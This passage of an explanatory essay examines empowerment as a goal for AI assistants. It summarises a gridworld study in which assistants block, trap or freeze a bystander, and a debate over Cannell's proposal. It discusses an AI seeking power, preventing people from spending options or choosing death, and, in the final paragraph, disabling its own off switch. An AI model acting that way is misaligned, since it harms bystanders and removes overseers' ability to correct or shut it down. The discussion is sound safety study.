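All these assistants serve one person, and their rewards ignore everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to a bystander. The simulations used grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, then got a new goal elsewhere. An assistant moved the boxes. Some assistants were rewarded for the user's empowerment, and others for bringing the user closer to the goal the assistant had inferred. Neither reward included the bystander.

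To estimate empowerment, the researchers' program tried each possible first action many times, followed it with two random steps and measured how much the first action revealed about the final position. They added up these values over an episode, discounting later ones, to get a total J for each agent. The bystander's disempowerment is

D = J_B(random assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

If D is positive, the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

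As a simplified example without the random steps, suppose the bystander chooses equally often among four moves, each leading to a different square. Its position then gives 2 bits of information about its choice. If the assistant blocks two of those squares with boxes, two of the moves leave the bystander where it is, and its position gives only 1.5 bits. Losing half a bit at each of 50 steps, with a discount rate of 0.99, adds up to about 20 bits.

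The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, out of 100 random layouts for each row.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

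In one layout, an assistant that could not pull boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant moved the boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. When assistants could freeze the bystander, those working towards an inferred goal froze it in nearly every layout. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so assistants rewarded for empowerment had less reason to stop it.

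Giving an assistant more power sometimes made it less harmful. An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment did less damage when it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

The rates near 50 per cent are hard to interpret because any decrease counts as disempowerment, so an assistant whose side effects were as often good as bad would produce the same figure. The rates also depend on what the assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user had nothing to gain from its release. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant, but this counted as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let it out.

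In a separate test, the user and the bystander had to collect a key before entering their goals, and the researchers varied the positions of the keys and goals across 110 layouts. An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This rate is far higher than any in the same column of the table, so how often the assistant disempowers the bystander depends heavily on the layout.

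The researchers then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, J_U + J_B. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Overall, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. Weighting the two people equally was a choice that the formula cannot justify. With ten bystanders, equal weights would give the user only one-eleventh of the total weight, and the assistant would have to know what each bystander could do.

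### Cannell's case for empowering humanity

Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that the same goal could make a far more powerful AI safe.

1. Knowledge, health, wealth and influence help with almost any long-term goal. The further ahead people plan, the more the best plans for different goals resemble one another.
2. An AI that empowers people therefore helps them to get whatever they turn out to want, so developers do not have to specify human values in detail.
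3. A powerful AI will need a model of itself and of other agents anyway, and some way to estimate empowerment.
4. The main difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one is then whose future empowerment it maximises.

Cannell adds that an AI that relied on a detailed model of human values would make growing errors as those values changed, while empowerment would remain useful whatever people came to value. He also thinks most technical obstacles to an AI that empowers people would equally obstruct one that empowers itself, so they are not a reason to prefer some other goal.

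The similarity in the fourth step is also a danger. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would produce a general power-seeking agent. Cannell concedes that an altruistic AI would also begin by gathering power, because power would help it serve people. Developers could not tell from an AI's words and actions whether it was altruistic. He hopes to find out by testing AIs in isolated simulations and examining their internal workings.

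### Options that people want to use up

Charlie Steiner, replying to Cannell, objected that an AI whose goal is for a person to be powerful has a reason to stop them from using up their power. Suppose someone has a ticket for any one of eight trains. They have 3 bits of choice until they board and, say, none afterwards. An assistant that always maximised their remaining options would keep them on the platform. Another commenter cited Du and colleagues' hovering copilot as a case where this had already happened.

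Cannell replied that the landing game was too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would preserve far more options than hovering. He also argued that much apparent spending is an exchange, as when a tourist pays for a submarine trip and gains knowledge and a story to tell friends. He accepted that some pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, use up options for no later benefit. For these he would add a learned model of what people want in the short term, which is why his title includes the word "almost".

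Steven Byrnes thinks the problem is broader. He argues that people want fun, friendship and an end to suffering for their own sake, even where evolution favoured these desires because they tended to make people more capable. Cannell expects the values furthest from empowerment to be the most likely to change anyway. Byrnes replies that whether the future is worth having depends on those values.

Byrnes also asked how the formula distinguishes an AI that spends Monday earning money for someone from one that spends Monday making them want power more. Either could leave the person more powerful from Tuesday onwards. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI could earn the money more efficiently itself, and that to empower a person it must preserve that person's identity. Steiner objected that the AI would treat identity only as a constraint and could change everything else about the person. Cannell's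 point about efficiency also no longer applies once a person's own wishes limit their power.

Cannell later suggested that an AI could aim to make people as powerful as possible by a set date, such as 2048, without caring how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the conflict over spending. But an AI with only this goal would not care about a disaster in 2049 either, so Cannell would combine a schedule of dates with the model of short-term wants. Whenever the schedule gave weight to a later date, the AI would again have some reason to discourage spending before it.

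Some choices are valuable because they remove options. Protesters, for example, chain themselves to trees so that they can't easily be persuaded to leave. The hardest case in the discussion was a person who decides to die after centuries of good life. Cannell answered that suicidal wishes usually come from suffering, and that a well-designed AI would relieve it and prevent the death. Another participant noted that several countries permit euthanasia. Cannell's answer is plausible for someone whose wish comes from a treatable illness, but it assumes that nobody could make this choice for good reasons.

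### Whose actions count, and over what horizon

An assistant with too short a horizon can obstruct the agent it is meant to help. Cannell cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant increased the number of places another agent could reach, without knowing that agent's goal. When the assistant looked far enough ahead, it let the other agent walk down a narrow tunnel to a reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside would have had few places to go.

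The formula also ignores whether people understand what their actions do. One commenter imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box that scrambles their every action and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. In a simpler example, a person has four buttons that each lead to a different outcome, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment. If the AI secretly rearranges the buttons, the person still has 2 bits but can no longer choose the outcome they want.

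Cannell's essay partly answers this. He notes that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation treats the money as already theirs. He would count only outcomes that a person could realistically work out how to reach. This would rule out the scrambling box, but the AI would then need an accurate model of what each person knows and can work out.

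The formula also doesn't specify whose empowerment to maximise. Cannell admits that maximising one person's power could be a tragic failure, and Yang and colleagues' bystanders show on a small scale how others could lose. Cannell would empower humanity as a whole, and perhaps animals and future digital minds, but he leaves open how to combine their scores. Adding them up counts an extra bit of empowerment equally whether it goes to a billionaire or a prisoner.

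Cannell thinks that an AI that wanted to empower people would also give them power over itself, so developers would not need to train it separately to accept correction. A working off switch does give people another option. But suppose people have 10 bits of empowerment each day with the AI running and 6 without it. If the AI expected them to turn it off and leave it off, it could preserve 4 bits a day by disabling the switch. It would then disable the switch, as an AI seeking its own empowerment would, but to keep people's options open rather than its own.
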